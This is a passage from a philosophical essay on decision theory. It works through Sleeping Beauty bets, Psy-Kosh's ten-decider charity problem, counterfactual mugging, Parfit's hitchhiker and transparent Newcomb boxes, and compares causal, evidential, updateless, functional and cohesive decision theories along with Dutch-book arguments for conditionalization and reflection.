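| 1 (no real die) | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.647 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.666 | 1.01 |

Real wakings would differ in many small ways, so someone who started as a halfer and conditionalized on everything she noticed would end up very close to 2/3. She would also have almost nothing to correct, because she would rarely have exactly the same experience twice.

However, an evidential decision theorist may think that her choice after a six is also evidence of what she does after other rolls. The number on the die doesn't affect whether the coupon is a good buy, so she probably decides the same way whatever she rolls. If she counts two purchases on tails while giving tails probability 11/17, she will pay up to about £0.79. At £0.75, always buying loses her 12.5 pence on average, as judged on Sunday. Her mistake, as in Conitzer's coloured rooms, is that she counts purchases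 at wakings where she doesn't roll a six, but only in cases where she rolls one at another waking.

### Ten people and a coin

Psy-Kosh, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, devised a problem in which a similar conflict arises among ordinary people, without amnesia or copying. The post *solve psykoshs nonanthropic problem* restates it more simply. Ten people who all want to help the same charity go into separate rooms, and an experimenter flips a fair coin. He makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

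| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

The best plan the ten can agree on beforehand is for everyone to say "nay", which gets the charity $700. If they all say "yea", it can expect only $550. Randomising doesn't improve on this, because the charity gets nothing when the deciders disagree. Unlike copies, these ten people could follow different instructions, but that doesn't help either. For example, if one person is to say "yea" and the other nine "nay", the charity can expect only $355.

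Suppose the experimenter tells one of them, Alice, that she is a decider. She had a 0.9 chance of being one on tails and a 0.1 chance on heads, so she now gives tails probability 0.9. She expects the other deciders to reason as she does. "Yea" therefore seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910, and "nay" $700. If every decider follows this reasoning, they all say "yea" and the charity gets $550 on average. Beforehand, the ten would give up as much as $150 of the charity's money to bind themselves to "nay".

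In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a halfer can deny that waking is evidence about the coin. Alice can't make a similar denial, because she has received ordinary news about a person who was there all along. Using her probability of 0.9 also works well in other decisions. Suppose the experimenter offers each decider a ticket for $80 that pays the charity $100 on tails. If every decider buys one, the charity gains $20 nine times on tails and loses $80 once on heads, for an average gain of $50. The tickets are worth buying at any price below $90, as a probability of 0.9 implies.

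Alice's reasoning goes wrong only when she combines this probability with the assumption that the other deciders will match her choice.

| What Alice assumes about the other deciders | Tails has probability 1/2 | Tails has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| They say "nay" whatever she does | "Yea" $50, "nay" $700 | "Yea" $10, "nay" $700 |
| They say whatever she says | "Yea" $550, "nay" $700 | "Yea" $910, "nay" $700 |

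She counts the nine deciders twice, first by treating tails as more probable because of them and then by treating her choice on tails as the choice of all nine. Beauty made the same mistake when she was an evidential thirder. In a thousand repetitions with everyone saying "yea", about 4,500 deciders would take part in a $1,000 donation and about 500 in a $100 donation. The average over deciders is $910, but the charity receives an average of $550 per donation.

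Alice's reasoning also leaves out what happens when she is not a decider. In that case, heads has probability 0.9, and a group that says "yea" can expect to raise only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $190. Adopting "yea" as a shared rule gains $210 when she is a decider and loses $510 when she isn't. Each case has probability 1/2, so the rule costs the charity $150 on average. She can't choose the best act for each piece of news separately, because the other people follow the same rule when she isn't a decider. The post's comments include a version of this explanation.

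Another commenter compares Alice with an outside observer who decides for the group. In this comparison, the deciders hold rocks, and the observer opens one door at random. She should say "yea" if she sees a rock, for an expected $910, and "nay" if she doesn't, for $700. This plan has an expected value of $805, so she would choose it beforehand and carry it out afterwards.

The ten people can't use the observer's rule, because people without rocks have no say. They are more like an observer whose host knows where the rocks are and always opens a door with a rock behind it. She would then learn nothing about the coin from seeing the rock, so she should say "nay".

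### Replies to the decider

Alice could follow the plan. The post gives "no points" to anyone who recommends this because of consistency or updateless choice without also finding the error in the $910 calculation. That seems fair, because someone who finds the calculation convincing will want to know what is wrong with it. But the plan may need less support than the post suggests. If Alice expects the other deciders to keep to it, then using her new probability of 0.9, she expects $700 from "nay" and only $10 from "yea". She is tempted to abandon the plan only if she thinks the others will abandon it when she does.

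A group without a plan has no such protection. Suppose Alice treats the others' choices as fixed and thinks that, on tails, they are equally likely to agree on "yea" or on "nay". The charity's expected donation is then $460 if she says "yea" and $385 if she says "nay", so she says "yea". Everyone saying "yea" is also stable, because when a decider expects the others to say it, the expected donation is $910 if she joins them and $70 if she says "nay".

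A second reply is that Alice should take credit for only a ninth of what the deciders achieve together on tails. A commenter works this out as 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100, or $110, for "yea", and 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700, or $140, for "nay". These figures are in the same ratio as $550 and $700. Becoming a decider multiplied the odds on tails by nine, and dividing the donation by nine cancels this out. To justify the division, the commenter imagines the experimenter dividing the money among the deciders, who each pass on their share.

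The same method gives the right answer for the tickets. On tails, the deciders together gain $180 for the charity, and one ninth of that is $20, the amount Alice's own ticket earns. Armstrong also notes that an agent's choice can depend on how much "responsibility" she takes for a joint decision.

But a ninth doesn't measure what Alice causes, because on tails any one decider can lose the entire donation by disagreeing with the rest. If Alice learned that the others would all say "yea", she should say "yea" too, for an expected $910 instead of $70. The method would still give her $110 for "yea" and $140 for "nay", so she would say "nay" and lose the donation nine times in ten. Sharing the credit works only if the deciders choose alike, and then it corrects for having counted them twice.

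In one variant, the share describes Alice's real influence. On tails, the experimenter picks one of the nine deciders at random and follows that person's answer. If Alice says "yea" instead of "nay", the tails case adds 0.9 × 1/9 × $300, or $30, to the expected donation, and the heads case subtracts 0.1 × $600, or $60. "Nay" is better by $30 whatever the other deciders say, so she doesn't need a plan or an assumption that they will answer as she does.

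The third reply treats the deciders as a team that chooses one rule. A commenter calls it the "collective of the deciders". Its membership depends on the coin, but it always has at least one member, so it learns nothing when the experimenter tells its members that they are deciders. It keeps its probability of 1/2 for tails and chooses "nay". On this account, Alice's mistake was to use her own probability of 0.9 while assuming that everyone answers alike. She may use 0.9 if she reasons as an individual, but then she controls only her own answer. To assume that everyone answers alike, she has to reason for the team and use its evidence.

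I find no simpler diagnosis than this one in the discussion of the problem. It also fits the outside observer, who has both the evidence and the power.

The team's reasoning suits people who share an aim. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that teams and AI agents judge a change by its effect on the payoff expected before the game starts, even when they can change only one act at a time.

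If the deciders don't share an aim, "yea" may be the better plan. Suppose the experimenter pays the full amount to each decider personally, and each cares only about her own money. Beforehand, each person values "yea" at half of $910, or $455, and "nay" at half of $700, or $350. They would all plan to say "yea", and would still want to after becoming deciders. One commenter defends "yea" in the original problem by valuing a pledge to say "nay" at $350, since it takes effect only if the person becomes a decider. That figure is right for the selfish version, but in the original the charity also benefits from what the others do when that person is not a decider.

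Some evidential decision theorists would keep both the probability of 0.9 and the assumption that the others will choose as they do. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that the leading rules for self-locating beliefs have their own epistemic justification, and that a poor fit with evidential decision theory is no reason to reject them. This argument is a good defence of Alice's belief about the coin, which the tickets also support. It is a weaker defence of "yea", because she can keep the belief and still doubt that the $910 measures what her choice does for the charity.

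### Copies with different tastes

Psy-Kosh's ten people learn different things but want the same outcome. Armstrong also considers copies whose tastes differ slightly, so that they can't assume they will decide alike. He first imagines a mystical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with each other. A causal decision theorist will refuse the brand, since accepting it would not cause anyone else to cooperate. But an ancestor of all the agents would want them all to take it. Armstrong thinks agents who can commit themselves can cooperate in the same way without a brand, by accepting self-confirming linkings, which come true if all the agents believe them.

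In Armstrong's example, Beauty's copies serve a common cause, and each can buy the coupon as before. Each copy also has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its colour. She gets nothing from another copy's enjoyment of it. He claims the copies can still safely believe they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5 pence (about £0.717).

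Suppose the colour is worth 5 pence to a copy who likes it, however the coin landed. If she assumes both copies will do the same on tails, she values buying at £1.05 − 3x/2, while a copy who doesn't care about the colour values it at £1 − 3x/2.

| Price | Value of buying to a copy who likes the colour | Value to a copy who doesn't | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.60 | +£0.15 | +£0.10 | Both buy |
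| £0.68 | +£0.03 | −£0.02 | Only the first buys |
| £0.75 | −£0.075 | −£0.125 | Both refuse |

At £0.60 and £0.75, the copies believe they will decide alike, and they do. At £0.68 this belief can be false, because one copy may like the colour and the other not, so each has to consider her own purchase separately. With even odds on the coin, a copy who likes the colour then expects to lose 13 pence by buying, and one who doesn't expects to lose 18 pence. Both therefore refuse, and they make the same decision only because neither assumed that they would.

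At £0.68, it doesn't help if the copies who like the colour assume only that others who like it will do as they do. On tails, the other copy has a 50% chance of liking it, so buying is worth £0.80 − 5x/4, which is positive only when x is below £0.64.

An original Beauty who cared about every copy's enjoyment would want the copies who like the colour to buy at any price up to about £0.717. At £0.68 she would pay up to 2.75 pence to make them buy. The consistency axiom does not require them to agree with her, because they care only about the cause and their own enjoyment.

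A self-confirming linking may not be the only one. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory can also be seen as accepting a linking, on which the other agent maximises utility as if the two decisions were independent. At £0.60, copies who accept that linking both refuse, which costs the cause 10 pence on average. Psy-Kosh's deciders have a similar difficulty. "All deciders will answer alike" comes true whether they choose "yea" or "nay", so it gives them no reason to prefer either. Using an outsider's probabilities, as Armstrong's theory requires, is not enough to decide between them either, because an outsider who heard that Alice was a decider would also give tails probability 0.9. To reach "nay", the deciders have to use the probabilities of an outsider who knows only what the whole group knows.

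Agents who differ may also have to negotiate who gets most of the gains from cooperating. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that they have already agreed on how to divide them fairly. He also leaves aside decisions that are probably but not certainly linked, which would include most cases where people merely expect others to reason as they do.

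## Should the later self keep to the plan once it knows which way the coin fell?

Psy-Kosh's deciders had trouble with their plan because several people might share one decision. A single agent with a good memory and no copies can have similar trouble. The best-known example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), another post on LessWrong.

You know that a being called Omega is honest and can predict your choices. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and now asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer has no other effects. Nesov adds that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so you can't pay for the sake of other selves who saw heads.

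| Conditional decision | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to pay if the coin lands tails. Once it has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. The plan already covers what to do after tails, so stating the consistency axiom in terms of conditional decisions doesn't remove the conflict. The same was true when the sponsor offered the concert organiser a bonus. If you had known about the deal before the toss and expected to refuse, you would have paid up to $4,950 to bind yourself to the plan.

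Nesov suggests binding yourself with a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse Omega, which would make paying $100 the cheaper option. But in his story you first hear of the deal after the toss, when it is too late to sign anything. The only reason you could then have to pay is that paying was the better plan.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability q, whether you would pay or refuse, paying is the better plan as long as q is above 0.505.

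One reader of the post offered a more realistic version. Two tickets are left in a raffle for $10,000, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and he asks you for the $100 it cost. Some readers would pay him. Others pointed out that you and Bob have a continuing friendship, and that he might have given you the winnings even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket. So being willing to repay Bob is weak evidence that you should pay Omega.

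### The driver and the transparent boxes

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses two similar problems. In the first, Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

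If the agent would pay, her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If she wouldn't, it is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. In the desert, she would therefore spend up to $979,010 to bind herself to pay. Once she reaches the city, she knows she is safe, and paying only costs her $1,000.

The second problem, from Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first box contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent will take the $1,000 if the second box is empty. Planning to leave the $1,000 when both are full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Planning to take both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The difference is again $979,010. The agent then sees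 two full boxes and can get $1,001,000 by taking both.

| Problem | What the later self knows | Plan | Cost of keeping to the plan | Price of binding beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Pay Omega | $100 | $4,950 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is safe in the city | Pay the driver | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes are full | Take one box | $1,000 | $979,010 |

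A causal decision theorist abandons the plan in all three cases, because keeping to it causes nothing good. An evidential decision theorist abandons it too. She takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem, but once she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Someone who makes updateless choices keeps to the plan in all three cases.

Causal and evidential theorists would both have bound themselves if they had planned early enough. A causal theorist would pay to bind herself only while doing so could still influence the prediction, but an evidential theorist would pay at any time before she looks in the boxes.

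Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that the descriptions influence people's intuitions, since death in the desert is vivid and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This seems right, and it makes the hitchhiker a poor test of whether plans have authority, because someone who feels grateful to the driver has a reason to pay her apart from any plan.

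### An act that matters elsewhere

The prospector could choose the best act for each test result separately because each term in the value of her plan depended on only one act. In Nesov's problem, the decision to pay after tails appears in both terms:

V = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000.

When you learn that the coin landed tails and conditionalize on that, you keep the first term and drop the second, which contained the whole benefit of paying.

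In the other two problems, the agent's act also affects how likely she is to face the choice. She reaches the city with probability 0.99 if she would pay and 0.01 if she wouldn't. Once she has arrived and conditionalizes on that, this difference no longer counts in her decision, but she can still say that she would probably be dead if she weren't someone who pays. In Nesov's problem, people who would refuse hear "tails" just as often as people who would pay, and they leave with $100 more. Someone who has heard "tails" has gained nothing from being willing to pay. This makes it the hardest of the three cases for someone who thinks the plan has authority.

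Sometimes keeping to a plan requires no sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. But paying can't get rid of termites. If she had thought there was a 10% chance of an infestation, a rule of paying would cost her an extra $900 on average, so beforehand she would have paid up to $900 to make herself refuse. A causal theorist refuses without needing to bind herself.

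Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reports a similar case from Frank Arntzenius, in which the news depends on the agent's own bet. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential theorist who hears that she will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. Beforehand, she planned to bet on the Yankees every time, expecting to make $7, so she would have paid up to $14 to bind herself to that plan.

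### Theories that follow the plan

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines an AI that knows its own program, S, and receives its memories and observations as input. It also has a list of programs that might describe the world, with a probability for each. The AI finds the places where these programs run S on its input, works out what would happen for each possible output, and gives the output with the highest expected utility. Even if its observations rule a program out, the AI does not set that program's probability to zero.

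Dai writes out Nesov's problem as a short program. An AI that starts with $100 expects to end up with $5,050 if it would pay and $100 if it wouldn't, so it pays.

Such an AI still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, it has to give the probability of red before each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and it scores more for accurate probabilities. The best rule is to give the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what conditionalization requires. An updateless agent acts differently from one that conditionalizes only when its action after an observation affects the outcome in a situation that the observation rules out.

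In Dai's first version, the AI chooses an output only for the input it has received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out a revised version, in which the AI first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for its actual input. The revision can matter when an agent must coordinate her responses to different inputs. In Nesov's problem, only the response to tails matters, so the AI pays in both versions. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* presents his theory for agents with copies as a version of updateless and functional decision theory.

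Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. If a predictor has an accurate model of that function, the prediction would change along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence and compare it to the relation between two calculators working out the same sum. Neither calculator influences the other, but their answers depend on the same mathematical fact.

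A functional decision theorist who sees two full boxes uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, namely her function's response to two full boxes. She doesn't conditionalize on it, so her calculation allows for the second box being empty even though she can see the million. She compares $990,010 with $11,000, the values the two plans had before the prediction, and takes one box. Levinstein and Soares defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

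Meacham's version, now usually called cohesive decision theory (his 2009 draft calls it "committal"), is closer to ordinary decision theory. It uses comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent might face. The agent finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from her initial probabilities and utilities, and does what it assigns to her present problem. She doesn't need an earlier plan or unusual willpower.

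Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that certain disasters don't count against standard decision theory if they happen only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. The good advice a theory would give someone with those options doesn't excuse any bad advice it gives someone without them.

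| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Refuse | Pay |
| Updateless | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Functional | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Cohesive, evidential form | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse |

The last three theories agree in these cases, but they differ in how they connect a choice with a prediction. Cohesive decision theory can value strategies evidentially or causally. In its causal form, the agent pays Omega only if having a strategy of paying would help cause Omega's prediction. In its evidential form, any correlation can count. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. If an agent initially regards a strategy of smoking as a sign of the lesion,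 the evidential form gives her a reason not to smoke. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision function returns.

Functional decision theory also combines two ideas that someone could accept separately. One is that predictions depend on your decision function (subjunctive dependence), and the other is that you should give weight to outcomes you know did not happen. A commenter on an essay by DiGiovanni, a critic of updateless choice, describes an agent who accepts subjunctive dependence but still conditionalizes on what she sees. She takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem, but she takes both transparent boxes and refuses to pay Omega. Keeping to the plan after tails therefore requires both ideas.

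### Paying for something you know you won't get

Nesov himself asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that is only counterfactual can count as winning. DiGiovanni thinks it can't. Defenders say that the agent with the transparent boxes is choosing a policy, and that taking one box makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that it makes the most money only according to someone who is uncertain what the boxes contain, and she now knows what they contain. Judging her policy by those earlier probabilities assumes that updateless choice is correct.

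Meacham makes the opposite accusation. Suppose someone asks why an agent should do what is reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current probabilities, he says, the question assumes that standard decision theory is correct. He thinks we should judge the theories by whether they give intuitively correct answers. I think both accusations are fair, and neither gives us a reason to prefer one set of probabilities over the other.

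In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that the theory violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic constraint that an agent who knows exactly what she will get from each option should choose the one that gets her the most. The constraint is very plausible, and someone who pays Omega after tails violates it. Any theory that satisfies it will abandon the plan in all three cases, so a defender of functional decision theory has to reject it when accurate predictions are involved.

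In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls some of the theory's recommendations "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A functional decision theorist would refuse, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't have threatened someone who refuses. But you have already received the threat, and as Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

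Yudkowsky and Soares accept an even more demanding example. A blackmailer asks for $1,000 and has started a program that will otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage. She blackmails people only if she predicts that they will pay, but she mistakenly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing is the better plan, because it costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. A functional decision theorist who receives the threat will therefore refuse and lose $1,000,000, even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

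### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by its results. In Newcomb's problem, agents who leave the $1,000 behind usually find $1,000,000 in the other box, while agents who would take both usually find it empty. They add that we would be glad if a daughter we love adopted functional decision theory, and that it would be odd to hide the correct theory of rationality from her in case it made her poorer.

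Schwarz replies that who does better depends on which agents we compare. Among people who hear that Omega's coin landed tails, those who refuse to pay end up $100 richer. Among all the people Omega deals with, those who would pay end up $4,950 richer on average. Schwarz thinks the second comparison makes sense if we are asking how an engineer should build a successful agent. But it compares people in different situations, and doesn't show that paying is the better choice for someone who has already heard "tails".

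In a symmetrical version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. People who always pay end up with $9,900 either way, and people who always refuse get nothing. An updateless reasoner would pay, but so would an evidential theorist, because what she does after heads is good evidence of what she would have done after tails, and she doesn't yet know whether she will get the $10,000. The example therefore counts against causal decision theory, but it doesn't show that anyone should give weight to a coin result she knows didn't happen.

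Critics can also invent situations in which followers of the theory do badly. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. A reader replied that this case should not count, because someone could construct one like it against any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. If someone punishes anyone who acts as a functional decision theorist would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, but a functional decision theorist can't avoid it.

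Schwarz has a counterexample that involves no such punishment. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows functional decision theory, he has children, and his life is much worse than a causal decision theorist's would be. Cohesive decision theory need not have this result. If the man's initial probabilities are the ones he had at the start of his life, he was already certain that he existed. If they are the ones he ought to have with no evidence, which Meacham also allows, the evidential form of cohesive decision theory may give the same advice as functional decision theory.

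Cohesive decision theory also has problems. Meacham considers an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends that she go, even though she expects to drink once she is there. If she followed Strotz's advice to choose the best plan you will actually follow, she would stay at home.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

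To compare her options, a functional decision theorist has to suppose that her decision function gives an output it doesn't give. This is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians make an impossible supposition to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it. If functional decision theorists did the same, they would have to conclude that taking both boxes would leave the second box empty, and also that it would leave it full. It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition, because if the function's output for one problem were different, its outputs for other problems might be different too.

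Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians already reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has worked out what her function returns would have to suppose something she knows to be impossible. MacAskill also objects that the theory is deeply indeterminate, which is hard to answer without an account of these suppositions.

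This objection does not affect every theory on which the agent should keep to the plan. Schwarz asks why the agent could not suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this problem. She can suppose this, and Meacham's strategies require only a supposition of this kind. Paying Omega is still the better plan, so these difficulties are not enough to justify refusing.

Another way to defend paying is to deny that you know how the coin landed. As in Newcomb's problem, you might be the predictor's simulation, in which case the coin might really have landed heads. If you give this probability 1/2, then even causal decision theory values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, which is what the plan was worth before the toss. But unlike in Newcomb's problem, this defence also requires that Omega would tell a simulation something false about the coin. It gives no reason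 to pay to someone who really knows that the coin landed tails.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz thinks we can get most of the benefits of functional decision theory without changing decision theory. Someone too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Someone who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate with her in a prisoner's dilemma. Both can follow causal decision theory. The hitchhiker could also survive if she hates to break her word. These agents would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

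*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a more recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes thinking of keeping to the plan as something like "cooperating with your past self". The reason to pay Omega then comes from outside decision theory, which the post argues makes the recommendations seem much less counterintuitive. This view helps explain how someone could pay without being confused about the coin. But anyone who cares about cooperating with their past self has an ordinary reason to pay, as the grateful hitchhiker does. The view still leaves someone who cares only about money without a reason to cooperate with a past self whose plan can now only cost them $100.

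## Does the earlier plan have authority over the later self?

Someone who pays Omega because she likes to cooperate with her past self is acting on her own preference. A plan with authority would require people without that preference to pay too. The best-known argument that later choices must agree with earlier plans is that if a bettor's later probabilities will differ from the ones she now plans by, a bookmaker can make her lose money for certain.

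### A certain loss

David Lewis devised the bets, and Paul Teller first reported them in print in 1973. Suppose a bettor gives an event E probability 1/2. Her probability for a hypothesis H given E is 0.6, so that is also the probability she would give H if she learned E and conditionalized. In fact, she will move to 0.8 if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three trades, each at a price she considers fair at the time.

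Before anyone knows whether E will happen, he pays her 60 cents for a bet on H, under which she owes him $1 if H is true. If E does not happen, they cancel this bet and she returns the 60 cents. She also bets 10 cents at even odds that E will happen. If E happens, he sells the bet on H back to her for 80 cents.

| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, sold for 60¢ and bought back for 80¢ | −20¢ | 0 |
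| Side bet on E | +10¢ | −10¢ |
| Total | −10¢ | −10¢ |

The bookmaker has to know how she will revise her probabilities, but he needs no other information that she lacks. If her probability for H given E is p and she will move to q on learning E, bets of $1 can guarantee her a loss of P(E) × |q − p| dollars. If she conditionalizes, q equals p and she loses nothing. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives an example in which the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.65 and bets of $100 cost the bettor $5.

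The 10 cents is also the most she would pay beforehand to stop herself from buying the bet back for 80 cents. At that point, she thinks buying it back would lose her 20 cents on average, and she gives E probability 1/2. The side bet merely spreads the 10-cent expected loss evenly over the two cases.

The same method applies to someone who would refuse Omega. Suppose she hears of the deal before the toss. If she bets $5,050 on tails at even odds and pays Omega when asked, she ends up with $4,950 however the coin lands. If she makes no bet and refuses, she ends up with nothing either way. DiGiovanni calls a sequence of acts a diachronic loss if another sequence would have turned out better. By this definition, passing up the bet and then refusing is a certain loss, even if she conditionalizes perfectly. If such losses proved irrationality, that sequence would be irrational. People who think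 she should obviously refuse therefore have a reason to distrust the betting argument.

Foresight only partly protects the original bettor. If the bookmaker offers the last trade only to people who made the first two, she can refuse those two trades and lose nothing. But if he will offer it anyway, she will still pay 80 cents after E for a bet she now thinks will be worth 60. She then expects to lose 10 cents on average, although the loss is no longer certain.

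### Trusting a later self

Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of bets in 1984 to defend a principle called reflection. Let P₀ be an agent's present probabilities and P₁ her later ones. Reflection requires that

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n.

In other words, on the supposition that she will later give H probability n, she should give it probability n now. This is often sensible. In one of Hedden's examples, an envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and you learn that you will be optimistic about your health after reading them, so you should already be optimistic. An agent who is sure that she will learn one member of a partition and conditionalize on it satisfies reflection automatically.

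The bets use the proposition E, that the bettor will give H probability 0.8 tomorrow. If she now gives H a probability of only 0.6 given E, she violates reflection, and the three trades cost her 10 cents as before.

But sometimes she should violate Reflection. Suppose she is going out drinking, and H is the hypothesis that she will be able to drive home safely. She expects to be 80% confident of H after a few drinks, but supposing that she will be, she is now 60% confident of it. To satisfy Reflection, she would have to raise her confidence to 80% while still sober, which would be foolish. In Hedden's other counterexample, she expects that in ten years she will have forgotten what she had for breakfast today, but she should not be unsure what it is while she is eating it.

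Philosophers have added exceptions to reflection for a later self who will be irrational or will have lost evidence, but the bets still produce a loss in those cases. The sober drinker loses 10 cents even though her present distrust of her later self is reasonable. David Christensen argued in 1991 that these counterexamples should also make us doubt the betting argument for conditionalization. According to Hedden, Rachael Briggs has tried to defend the argument for conditionalization, but not the one for reflection, by pointing to a difference between the two sets of bets, and Anna Mahtani has disputed her defence.

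### A couple with one bank account

Christensen also replied that a bookmaker can take money from a couple in the same way. Suppose a wife gives H probability 0.6, her husband gives it 0.8, and they share a bank account. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on H from her for 60 cents and sell it to him for 80. The account loses 20 cents whether or not H is true. We would not infer that either spouse is irrational, or that one has to adopt the other's probability.

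Hedden thinks one person at two times is not relevantly different from two people, and compares the bettor's two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. To apply this to the original example, suppose the bookmaker adds a cent to each deal to make it attractive. The early deal is the sale and the side bet, and the late deal is the repurchase after E.

| Deals the bettor accepts | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self, who has learned E |
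|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Early deal only | +1¢ | −9¢ |
| Late deal only | −9.5¢ | +1¢ |
| Both | −8.5¢ | −8¢ |

Each self does better by accepting its own deal, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had accepted. Most people think two prisoners can end up in this position without either being irrational, and Hedden says the same of the two selves. Unlike prisoners, who usually care only about themselves, the bettor's selves want the same money. The husband and wife also want the same money, and a difference in their probabilities is still enough to cost them 20 cents.

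A better reason for treating the bettor differently is that her later self has all her earlier self's evidence plus E. The earlier self had already considered what E would show about H. So unlike many couples, the two selves can't explain their disagreement by pointing to different evidence.

Hedden can accept this. He contrasts a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything with a conference of physicists who each favour a different one. In his view, the physicists at the conference may disagree only because they have different evidence, and people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs. If E supports just one probability for H, then at least one of the bettor's two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.8, is wrong, and we can criticise her for that without a rule about consistency over time.

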